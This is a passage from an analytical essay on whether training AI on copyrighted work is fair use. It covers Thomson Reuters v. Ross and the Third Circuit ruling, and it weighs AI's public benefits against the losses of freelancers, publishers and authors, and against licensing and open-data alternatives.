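Ross argued that it benefited the public by improving access to the law. Judge Bibas replied that judicial opinions were already free, and that the public has "no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law". He said Ross could have created its own questions, or hired people to do it, without copying. He added that copyright encourages people to build useful things such as research tools, and that those who build them earn the right to be paid.

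### When the copying is itself the benefit

While Ross's appeal was pending before the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, that court decided another case in which public benefit counted heavily for the copier. ASTM, a private body, writes technical standards that governments often make legally binding by citing them in building codes, so a builder may have to obey a text that ASTM owns. UpCodes, which runs an online database of building codes, posted the standards, and ASTM asked a judge to order it to stop while the lawsuit continued. The trial judge refused, and in April 2026 the Third Circuit agreed that UpCodes would probably win on fair use.

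The appeals court held that UpCodes had a purpose of its own, which the judges described as "making the law freely accessible", according to *Court Rules in Favor of Public Access to Information*. That purpose required copying, because nobody can show people a law's text without reproducing it. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the decision, *ASTM v. UpCodes Inc* (2026), adds that UpCodes' status as a business did little to help either side. Anyone with an account could read the current standards free, and customers paid for the company's other tools.

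Nobody had to predict the public benefit in this case. As soon as UpCodes posted a standard, people could read a rule that binds them, and they would lose that access if the company removed it. In AI training, the public gets nothing from the copying itself, and any gain comes later, through a product the developer chooses to build and can price as it likes. *UpCodes* is therefore a bit like the old grist mill, where people could see what they were getting and had a right to use the mill for a fixed toll, except that UpCodes has no legal duty to keep access free.

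Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, still saw the *UpCodes* decision as a possible path to victory for AI companies, but warned that the precedent might not transfer easily. The Third Circuit evidently thought the decision might matter to the Ross appeal, since it ordered both sides to file extra briefs about it, according to the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Ross asked the judges to reverse its loss based on that ruling. Thomson Reuters replied that UpCodes gave people the law, whereas Ross had copied editors' summaries to sell a rival service.

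### National security and a search engine for lawyers

By March 2026, Ross was claiming public benefits well beyond better legal research. That month, its lawyers sent the appeals court a letter about a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), Ross argued that Anthropic's court filings confirmed that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, because the government relies heavily on AI models and the models need training data.

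The letter shows how easily an argument about the benefits of one product can become an argument about a whole technology. The military may well depend on AI, but it didn't depend on Ross, which had been closed for five years and whose program could only find passages in court opinions. Ross was really arguing that a ruling against it would set a precedent that also restricted the companies that supply the Pentagon. A court can reasonably consider how its rule would affect others. But if the importance of AI in general counted in favour of every AI company, the fourth factor would no longer help courts tell good cases from bad ones, which is what O'Connor feared would happen to "public use".

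Ross also pointed to a statement by the Justice Department, but Thomson Reuters told the judges that the statement didn't support fair use, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) joined library associations and the Internet Archive in a brief supporting Ross and asking the court to reverse the ruling.

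At the Third Circuit hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, defended competition as a public good. The transcript, *Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), shows that the three judges were more interested in the product. Judge Emil Bove kept asking what differences from Westlaw a lawyer would have noticed. Davies eventually said that the two products were, at some level, the same for someone looking for a case, though Ross's answers were always direct quotations and so couldn't be made up.

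Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves asked whether Ross could have taken the same opinions and written its own questions, and Davies conceded that it could. The concession matters because if Ross could have built the same search engine without the headnotes, the public would have had the benefit either way, and the copying saved only Ross's time and money.

Davies had a better argument about the market for training data. He said that Ross was the only company that had used headnotes in this way, and that no fair use would be safe if an owner could defeat it by announcing that it would have liked to sell the same thing. Judges Alsup and Chhabria had accepted this circularity objection. The argument was weaker here because Thomson Reuters had used its own headnotes to train an AI search feature in Westlaw, although the two sides disagreed about how similar that feature was to Ross's product.

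### The Third Circuit's ruling

On 29 September 2026 the court ruled for Thomson Reuters. It was the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The judge who had questioned Davies about the alternatives wrote the opinion.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) began by calling the appeal "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although Ross had presented it as a case about the future of AI in law. She accepted that AI would affect how people work, make art and study the law, but wrote that new technology often comes up in copyright cases and courts apply the usual principles to it. She also noted that Ross's program was not generative, because it returned existing passages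 rather than creating new expression.

On the first factor, the court held that Westlaw and Ross used the headnotes for the same ultimate purpose, helping people find relevant law. Ross had argued that it used them only inside the training process. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work* (2026) quotes the court's reply that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference", which left the use minimally transformative at best. Alsup and Chhabria had both found training highly transformative. The results can be reconciled because Claude and Llama write new text on any subject, while Ross's program did much the same job as Westlaw.

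Much of the rest of the court's decision depended on whether Ross needed to copy the headnotes. In earlier cases, judges had let software companies copy a rival's code when there was no other way to make programs work together. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but its contractors used headnotes because that was easier. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court answered, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

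The Third Circuit required the copier to show something closer to real need than the weak form of necessity used in eminent domain, which Ross would have satisfied.

The court was also harder on Ross than Bibas had been about the amount taken. Ross said it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work, and that Ross had taken more than it needed because the opinions were freely available and its use had no transformative purpose. Only the second factor favored Ross, and only slightly. On the fourth factor, the court found harm to both the value of Thomson Reuters's work and its potential markets, according to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026).

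Ross told the appeals court that its copying would widen access to the law and that a loss would stall the development of AI. Neither argument succeeded. The court's findings on necessity leave both with little force, because people could access the law without the headnotes, and developers could continue their work by writing their own training questions at some expense. On those findings, Ross would probably have lost even if everyone agreed that its search engine was of great benefit to the public.

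The public still lost something when Ross closed. Ross offered plain-language search when, by its account, Westlaw had nothing comparable, and a lawsuit forced it to close years before any court decided whether it had done anything wrong. Small firms can't easily survive such a wait. This is a reason for clear rules and quick decisions, and developers are entitled to raise it, though it doesn't establish that the copying was fair.

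### How far the ruling reaches

Lawyers disagree about *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, largely according to whom they represent. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders, Kevin Madigan argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that makers of generative AI have reason for concern. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group favouring wide access to knowledge, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately.

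The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York and California, which have most of the important generative AI cases. Its facts were also unusually bad for the developer. Ross advertised against Westlaw, hoped to replace it, and had a free alternative source for the same information. A company that trains a chatbot on novels can truthfully say that its product is a different kind of thing from the works it copied.

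The focus on the final product should carry over. If the purpose of training is whatever the model is sold to do, a general model has many purposes, and some of its uses compete with the works it was trained on. Writing news summaries competes with newspapers, for example, while predicting protein structures does not. A judge who followed this method might find that the same training run was fair use of one group's works but not another's, and the developer's best evidence of public benefit could come from products unrelated to the plaintiffs' work.

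### All or nothing

Because fair use is all or nothing, a judge can't allow a developer to copy without permission on the condition that it pays. Oracle sought about $9 billion from Google but received nothing because Google's copying was ruled fair use. If an AI developer won because its models benefited the public, authors would also receive nothing, however large the benefit.

In eminent domain, a public benefit justifies overriding the owner's refusal, but the government must still pay the owner. In a fair use case, the benefit must also justify leaving the owner unpaid, so a benefit large enough for a taking may not be enough. Under the fourth fair use factor, judges can weigh public gains against the owner's losses, but the factor doesn't direct them to consider whether the developer could share those gains with the owner and still go ahead. Judge Chhabria came close to considering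 this in *Kadrey v. Meta* when he wrote that the companies would find a way to pay, but he could use the point only to reject their argument, not to order payment.

A judge who thinks that a model is valuable and that the authors whose work trained it deserve payment can act on only one of those beliefs, which probably distorts decisions in both directions. Ruling for the developer leaves the authors unpaid, while ruling against it exposes the developer to damages that start at $750 a work for works registered in time. Over millions of books, that can come to far more than any licence would have cost.

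Public benefit can still matter after a developer loses on fair use. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test many courts also use for copyright, the Supreme Court held that an owner who proves infringement doesn't automatically get an order to stop it. The judge must consider, among other things, whether damages would be enough and whether an order would harm the public interest. An AI company with an important model could therefore reuse its evidence of public benefit to ask the court to let it keep the model and pay. That result would look much like eminent domain. A developer has little reason to ask for it, though, while it could still win on fair use and pay nothing.

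## What has the public gained so far, and what have creators lost?

New London never got its hotel, shops or housing, so critics of that taking only have to point to the empty land. Critics of AI training have a harder case to make, because by December 2026 AI had delivered a good part of what its makers promised, some of it remarkable. The argument is therefore mostly about what produced these benefits and who is losing out.

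### What the developers promised

On 13 March 2025, two companies answered a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan. OpenAI (2025) asked the government to preserve the ability of American models to learn from copyrighted material. In Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company asked for much the same. Both described what the public would get:

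| Kind of benefit | What OpenAI promised | What Google promised |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | "Unprecedented economic growth" and higher productivity | An economy transformed for the better, and "a golden era of opportunity" |
| Science and medicine | More discoveries and better healthcare | AI that can "revolutionize healthcare" and speed up discovery |
| Access to knowledge | Better education, and innovations "that deliver even more knowledge" | Software that searches scientific papers for new ideas |
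| National security | A lead over China that protects "democratic AI" | Continued American leadership in a global contest |

Each company also predicted how training would affect the people whose work it wanted to use. OpenAI wrote that training makes something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". Google wrote that copyright exceptions allow training "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and spare developers long negotiations. Neither company cited evidence for its prediction.

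The promises have varied with the audience. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, Google (2025) put the benefits of AI to the UK at up to £400 billion by 2030, but that estimate covers all AI, not the effect of the copyright change the company wanted. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI spoke of hard problems in healthcare, science and education. By June 2026, Google's head of UK public policy was warning that British copyright law "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the UK's AI economy because companies go abroad to train their models, according to Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026).

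In court, OpenAI has put more weight on the benefits to writers. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against the Authors Guild and other plaintiffs, its lawyers wrote that the most relevant benefits are those authors themselves get from using ChatGPT. This makes sense after *Google v. Oracle*, where Justice Breyer suggested asking about such benefits.

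The government soon adopted the industry's view. According to Shimel, OpenAI made its request in March 2025, a White House framework declared in March 2026 that training on copyrighted material is lawful, and the Justice Department filed its brief that September. Shimel accepts that the sequence doesn't prove OpenAI dictated anything. But the department gave two scientific examples, a disproved conjecture and faster protein design, and for both it cited web pages that OpenAI and Anthropic had written about their own products.

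### Which benefits have arrived

Mathematics is the clearest success. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The Justice Department's example of one conjecture now seems to understate this progress.

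In medicine, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, the medical news site ecancer reported in January 2026.

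This is as good as medical evidence gets, but it is an awkward example for a company defending its use of novels, because the software reads X-ray images. Google has a similar problem, since it supported its promises about health and science partly by citing the Nobel Prize its researchers won for predicting the structure of proteins. The companies' most impressive examples are often the ones least related to creative work. The next section is about whether particular benefits needed such work.

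Judging by use, access to knowledge has grown. OpenAI counted more than 400 million ChatGPT users in March 2025. In late 2026, it said in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that more than a billion people were using its models each week. It says people use them to find their way through the health system, learn new skills and run small businesses, and that the government of Iceland is using them to help preserve the Icelandic language. The Justice Department's lawyers described an independent writer who had taught physics and used a chatbot to help him challenge the New York Times's coverage of water use by data centres.

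The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American users of generative AI gained about $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid, in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article. They asked Americans how much money they would accept to go without generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. The question is meant to measure how much better off people are than they would be with a search engine or a library, which anecdotes and user counts can't show. The figure is rough because people find it hard to put a price on something they mostly get free, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the gain to be trivial. Many more people use AI now than in 2024.

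Gains in economic output have been harder to find than gains in convenience. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A 30% rise in releases is still large compared with the effect of most inventions, but a forecast based on coding activity would have overstated it several times over.

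National security is the hardest promised benefit to check. OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had unlimited data while American companies lost fair use, the AI race would be "effectively over". American companies have kept training without general permission and still make the strongest public models, so nobody has seen what happens when they lose fair use. Much military use is also secret. The models probably help analysts sort through intelligence, as the Justice Department says, but outsiders can't tell how much.

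### Who gets the gains

Faivre and Cen, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the people who profit from AI are generally not the ones who bear its costs. They give creators and people living near data centres as examples of those who bear the costs. In June 2025, households in part of Ohio faced a $27 increase in their electricity bills, partly because data centres needed so much power.

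Their argument is right about many of the people who lost, but it leaves out most of those who gained. If Collis and Brynjolfsson are even roughly correct, ordinary users have received far more value than they have paid for. The same economists estimate that the main AI companies earned only about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States in 2024, less than a tenth of the estimated gain to users. That is an unusually good deal for customers, and it is the industry's strongest argument about how the gains are distributed. New London's taxpayers, by comparison, got almost nothing for their money.

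Workers gained less, at least at first. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Using a chatbot had no measurable effect on either, and the researchers could rule out an average change of more than 1%. But their data end in 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

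AI companies have so far made their owners rich without making much profit. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but still had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company went public in November, and investors betting on future profits valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

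Much of the money goes on to the companies' suppliers. Fortune reports that Anthropic had promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Training a model requires chips, electricity and text. Developers have contracts with the companies that supply the chips and electricity and pay them the market price, but most of the people who wrote the text have no contract. Anthropic did agree to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, covering about 500,000 titles, to settle claims about pirated copies rather than training. That is less than a thousandth of the company's value on its first day of trading.

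Creators are also among the users. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, cite an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, which found that 86% used generative AI. Adobe sells such tools, so it has an interest in a high figure. The survey also doesn't show that the 86% are better off, because an illustrator may use AI simply to keep up with others who do. Woodbridge and O'Hare compare this figure with responses to the British government's consultation on copyright and AI. Of those who answered through the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3% supported the government's own proposal. These people cared enough to fill in a form, so they don't represent everyone. The two findings are compatible, because someone can find a tool useful and still think its maker should have paid for the material.

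### What freelancers lost

Freelance marketplaces provide some of the best evidence of harm, because clients post their jobs openly and a fall in demand shows up quickly. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu used more than a million posts on a large freelancing site to compare writing and coding jobs, which a chatbot can do at least partly, with jobs that depend on manual skill. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to the others. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid better.

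Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou tracked freelancers in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the most exposed occupations saw their monthly jobs fall by about 2% and their earnings by about 5%, relative to those in other fields. The researchers found a similar pattern after the release of image generators. Freelancers with strong records were not protected, and the best may have lost more.

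The losses in earnings are much smaller than the fall in posts. Some freelancers presumably took other kinds of work, and the two studies measured different things. Both used sound methods, since a general slump in freelancing would have affected the comparison groups too. But their data stop in 2023. A client who found a chatbot's copy too clumsy then may well accept it today, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the size of the loss in 2026. They also don't cover novelists, staff reporters or songwriters, who don't find work this way.

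These losses come from competition with AI. A copywriter whose client switches to a chatbot loses the same income whether or not the model learned from her articles. If developers had licensed every word, she might have received a small fee, but she would still have lost the client. The losses are therefore weaker evidence that copying without consent caused them, and payment for training would replace only part of what some creators have lost.

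### Fewer visits to publishers

Publishers worry about losing readers. Shimel describes the old arrangement, in which search engines copied publishers' pages but sent readers back to them. A chatbot or AI summary can answer a reader's question from the publisher's reporting, so the reader may never visit the site.

*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), a Pew Research Center study, tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, with their agreement. Users clicked on an ordinary link in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary at the top of the results, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits with a summary.

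The gap is large, but the summaries don't explain all of it. Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others, and a person who only wants to know the boiling point of ethanol may not click on anything even without a summary. The harm may also have less to do with training than it seems, because an AI summary usually draws on pages that the search engine fetches at the time. A company could stop training on news and still produce one. The Department of Justice treats this as a separate matter and points out that publishers can sell access to current or paywalled material whatever the courts decide about training. That option works for a publisher with something to withhold, but it helps less if readers can get the same facts from a summary of another publisher's story.

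Google, whose search engine produced the summaries in the Pew study, had told the White House in the same month that training exceptions did not significantly affect rights holders. The Pew finding doesn't strictly contradict that claim, because it concerns search rather than training, but the distinction probably matters little to a newspaper losing visitors.

### Books and the problem of measuring harm

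The fullest dispute over lost book sales is in the OpenAI case in New York. In September 2026, both sides asked for a ruling without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein has since accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, looked for harm in three ways. He found no systematic drop in sales of the plaintiffs' books after OpenAI launched its products. He tested the prices of some of the books and found no significant effect. He also compared sales of more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books with sales of a control group that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no significant difference. This is useful evidence, and OpenAI's lawyers point out that the plaintiffs offered no statistical analysis of their own in reply.

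The control group can show whether a book loses sales because it was in the training data, but not whether AI-written books are hurting books in general. A flood of machine-made thrillers would reduce sales of thrillers whether or not OpenAI had copied them, so the comparison wouldn't detect the harm. Leonard also left out some of the plaintiffs' books, in part because they hadn't sold enough. The plaintiffs include famous novelists such as Jonathan Franzen, and readers who want a Franzen novel will rarely settle for something else. Leonard's figures therefore provide little evidence about the unknown writers whom Judge Chhabria thought most at risk.

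The plaintiffs' evidence is harder to judge because much of it is secret. In their motion, the Authors Guild (2026) and the other plaintiffs say that AI books are competing at the highest levels of sales and that OpenAI and Microsoft foresaw the harm to human authors, but most of the supporting passages are redacted. The plaintiffs also argue that they don't need figures, because OpenAI has the burden of proof and judges may rely on logical inference about what would happen if everybody trained this way. That argument may be legally sound, but it doesn't show how many sales writers have lost.

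The authors had one study on the subject, *Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books*, by their expert Tuhin Chakrabarty. In October 2026 Judge Stein barred them from using it (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft had alleged that the authors' own lawyers paid for the research. The authors' side denied this under oath, but told the court on 2 October that they would stop relying on the paper, and the judge granted the companies' unopposed motion four days later. He did not decide who had paid for the research or reject it on its merits. OpenAI's public account presents the lawyers' funding as an established fact.

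The sales evidence in the most important pending case comes from a company's own expert, and the main study on the other side is gone. Nobody has shown that famous authors have lost sales to AI. There are no good published figures on whether obscure authors have gained or lost sales because of it.

### A flood of music that few people play

Music shows why the number of AI works is a poor measure of harm. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which make up more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, so real listening is probably even lower.

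The number of streams suggests that human musicians have lost very little of their market to AI, at least on Deezer, although counting only uploads would suggest they had lost half. Similarly, OpenAI's lawyers rightly say that the AI-written books on sale at Amazon do not prove harm unless people buy them instead of the plaintiffs' books.

However, Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so a service that promoted them could see a much higher share of streams go to them. An average can also hide a concentrated loss, and Deezer's figures don't show whose streams the AI tracks replaced. Listeners who want a particular singer won't accept a substitute, but a café that wants quiet piano music might, so a 3% share taken mostly from people who make background music would hurt them badly.

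The market for stock pictures, where buyers often just want something suitable, may be closer to that case. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied an online image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated pictures and labelled them. Buyers got more varied and better pictures, while artists who didn't use AI lost ground. The same change caused both the gain and the loss, so the public's claims of benefit and the creators' claims of harm can both be true.

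### Is there less new human work?

Creators warn that the public will eventually lose too if writers and artists go unpaid, and the Authors Guild quotes the *Internet Archive* ruling on the danger of a "dearth of creative activity". Nobody can yet test this for novels or songs, because writers take years to finish a book, many would write for very little money, and AI has made it easier for some people to start.

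The best evidence of a fall in supply comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions without pay. AI developers have used such sites for training. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared activity there with activity on similar sites in Russia and China, where few people could use ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. Experienced members cut back about as much as beginners, and the quality of the posts didn't change, so the site was not just losing its weakest questions.

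Most of those programmers were probably glad to get a faster answer. But they now get it in a private chat, so other people can't look up the question and answer later.

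## How much of the benefit depends on using creative work without consent?

Users, patients and mathematicians have already gained a good deal from AI. Not all of that gain can help justify using creative work without consent, because developers would still build AI in some form if authors won the right to refuse. The attributable benefit is the part of the gain that the public would lose if developers had to license the works or do without them. It could be anything from almost nothing to most of the total.

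A developer that can't copy a work without consent can buy a licence, wait to use the work until it has permission, or train only on public-domain works, which have no copyright, and openly licensed works, whose owners have given everyone permission in advance. The benefit that depends on using work without consent is the value of copying now without asking, minus the value of the best of these options or combination of them.

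Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on everything would be worth 100 to the public. A model trained on licensed works might be worth 96, because the developer pays for licenses and loses some material. Using only public-domain and open text might reduce the value to 85, and a year's delay might reduce it to 90. Copying without consent then adds 4, the difference between 100 and the best alternative. A developer could fairly reply that 4% can still be a large sum. If American users gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, as Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated, 4% of that is nearly $4 billion a year.

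The Swedish mammography trial shows most clearly why total benefit is the wrong figure. Software that reads X-rays is trained on X-rays, so radiologists would find just as many cancers if a court forbade all unlicensed training on creative work. None of the software's benefit depends on using creative work without consent.

Chatbots are at the other extreme, since someone who asks one to draft a letter relies directly on the writing it learned from. The mathematical results are somewhere in between. General language models learned from an enormous amount of text before they proved anything, and the novels in it presumably helped less than the textbooks and research papers. Measuring how much the novels helped would require training a second model of the same size without them, which would be very expensive.

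*Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*, an article about training on scientific papers, reports that OpenAI has called it "impossible" to build the best current models without copyrighted works. This is probably true, because copyright covers nearly everything written in living memory. If OpenAI is right, developers can't replace everything they use now with public domain works, but they might still be able to license what they need, since licensed works are copyrighted too.

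### What books add to a model

Much of the direct evidence is about books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained why Meta wanted them. About two-thirds of the data for the first two versions of Llama came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and writing on the web varies widely in quality. Books are usually well written. They are also "long but consistent", as one of Meta's expert witnesses put it, which makes them good for training a model to answer long prompts and use what a person said early in a conversation. One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

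This shows what Meta's engineers believed, which is some evidence but not a measurement. Jane Austen's novels are also long, consistent and grammatical, and Meta was already using books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works. But Austen's novels lack modern prose and recent knowledge.

*Stacked from One* (2026), a paper on helping models handle longer texts, includes a small test of what modern books add. The researchers trained models with and without Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books, and measured how well each predicted the next word in scientific papers, old books and mathematical proofs. The models trained without Books3 did worse. The researchers hypothesize that expert writing made the difference. They didn't test replacing Books3 with licensed or older books, so the results don't show how much of the gap those books would have filled.

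In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They couldn't retrain these models, so they looked for a nearly accidental reason that some books were in Books3 and others weren't. Books3's compiler had taken the books from one pirate library, and most of them dated from 2011 to 2020. A book's chance of inclusion therefore depended heavily on its publication year, which shouldn't otherwise have much effect on a model. Economists call such a factor an instrumental variable.

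They took up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, and blanked out one name in each passage. The model has to supply the missing name, such as Grover in a passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*. People who don't have the book in front of them score about zero on tests like this.

Inclusion in Books3 raised the share of correct answers by 21–23% for OpenAI's two models and by 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and a large version of Llama. It made no detectable difference for a small version of Llama. The percentages are relative increases. OpenAI's models typically got only 11 or 12 names right in every 100, and inclusion in Books3 added between two and three more.

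The law professor Matthew Sag dismisses the finding in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* as a product of the method and of a very narrow idea of performance. He is right that the test is narrow, as Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge. A model that can fill in Grover's name has kept something from the book, but few people would call that a public benefit. His objection to the method is harder to judge. A book from 2022 has had less time than one from 2018 to attract quotations and summaries online, which could also affect the score. But the result held when Jia and Nagaraj accounted for each book's number of reviews and ratings.

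The effect was much larger for little-known books. People quote and summarise famous books all over the web, so a model can learn a lot about them without the full text, but there is little such material for obscure books. Jia and Nagaraj conclude that owners of unusual material should have more bargaining power. That may be true of a specialist publisher, but developers are unlikely to contact an obscure novelist.

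### Training only on open text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and two models trained on it, both called Comma. One learned from a trillion tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and the other from two trillion. In tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding, both outperformed the models chosen for comparison, which had learned from the same amount of unlicensed text.

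The researchers also trained a set of much smaller models on different collections of text, to see what the data alone contributed:

| Training data | Average score on standard tests |
|---|---|
| Comma's public-domain and openly licensed text | 40.8 |
| The Pile, a well-known unlicensed collection that includes Books3 | 39.6 |
| Common Corpus, an earlier open collection | 37.6 |

Comma's data also nearly matched OSCAR, a large collection of ordinary web text. The 1.2-point lead of Comma's data over the Pile is too small to prove that open text is better, but if pirated books were indispensable, the Pile should have scored clearly higher. The gap between the two open collections is larger than the gap between Comma's data and the Pile, so careful selection seems to have mattered more than whether the owners had agreed.

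These results are encouraging for small models but are limited evidence about larger ones. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and eight terabytes of text is roughly two trillion. A developer working at that scale would run out of open text long before it had enough, a shortage the Comma models never faced. In the larger of the two comparisons, the Comma model trained on a trillion tokens answered 42% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, far below the leading models. The tests also don't measure how well a model writes short stories or explains last month's news, where modern creative work would probably help most.

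The Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes said at a panel, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences as *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026), that developers now need much more data to get smaller and smaller improvements from this stage of training. If so, giving up part of the data reduces performance by less than its share of the total would suggest. A developer limited to open text would probably still fall behind its rivals on a general chatbot, and less so on mathematics or code, but the small models alone aren't enough to estimate either loss reliably.

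The benefit of copying without permission, compared with licensing, can also change over time. Fagan (2026) warns that AI summaries threaten the websites developers increasingly depend on by drawing away their readers. If unpaid use leaves less new writing to train on, copying without permission could bring more benefit than licensing for the first few models but less for later ones.

### One book and a million books

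Developers and their defenders make two seemingly conflicting claims, that creative work as a whole is indispensable and that each work is worth almost nothing. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), Sag puts the contribution of any single work to a training set of trillions of tokens at approximately zero.

Both claims can be true, because a model may lose little without any one work and still depend on the works as a whole. Losing one taxpayer would hardly affect a city, but the city couldn't run without taxes. The economist Abhishek Nagaraj said at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences panel that each work is valuable in combination with the others. Similarly, a single strip of land under a railway may be useless except as part of the line.

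One landowner who refuses to sell a strip of land can stop a railway, but a model trained without one novel works just as well. Unlike the obstinate landowner whom Nevada's judges worried about in 1876, a novelist can't hold out for a high price, because the developer can drop the book and carry on.

If each work adds almost nothing, a developer loses almost nothing by respecting a refusal. A developer that sincerely believes this should be happy to leave out any author who asks. The loss would become serious only if a large share of authors refused, and many of them would presumably agree if the developer paid them. Others don't need payment. Nagaraj has talked to academics who want AI systems to use their writing free of charge.

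Owners of large collections are the ones with real power to hold out. A few record companies control much of the world's popular music, and a program that composes songs would be worse if they all refused. But a developer can easily find these owners and negotiate with them, and they have a reason to sell. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, Suno and Udio, two companies whose programs generate songs, trained on commercial recordings without permission, then signed licences with Warner Music Group in late 2025. One of Suno's investors had said earlier that they probably wouldn't have invested if the company had started with record label deals, because it needed to build the product without constraints.

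That remark is some of the best evidence for the developers because it suggests that asking first could have prevented a company from existing, not just slowed it down. But it is an investor's guess about one start-up, and Warner's later deal shows that permission was available to a company with a working product. Suno's case is therefore stronger evidence for the value of copying early than for a permanent need to copy without permission.

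### Could developers have asked?

If holdouts aren't the main obstacle, the remaining reason for overriding consent is transaction costs, the costs of finding owners and bargaining with them. The law professor Pamela Samuelson told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences panel that copyright covers a Reddit post as well as a novel. A training set drawn from the web therefore has an enormous number of owners. Many use pseudonyms, have died or don't know that they own anything, so nobody can negotiate with all of them one at a time.

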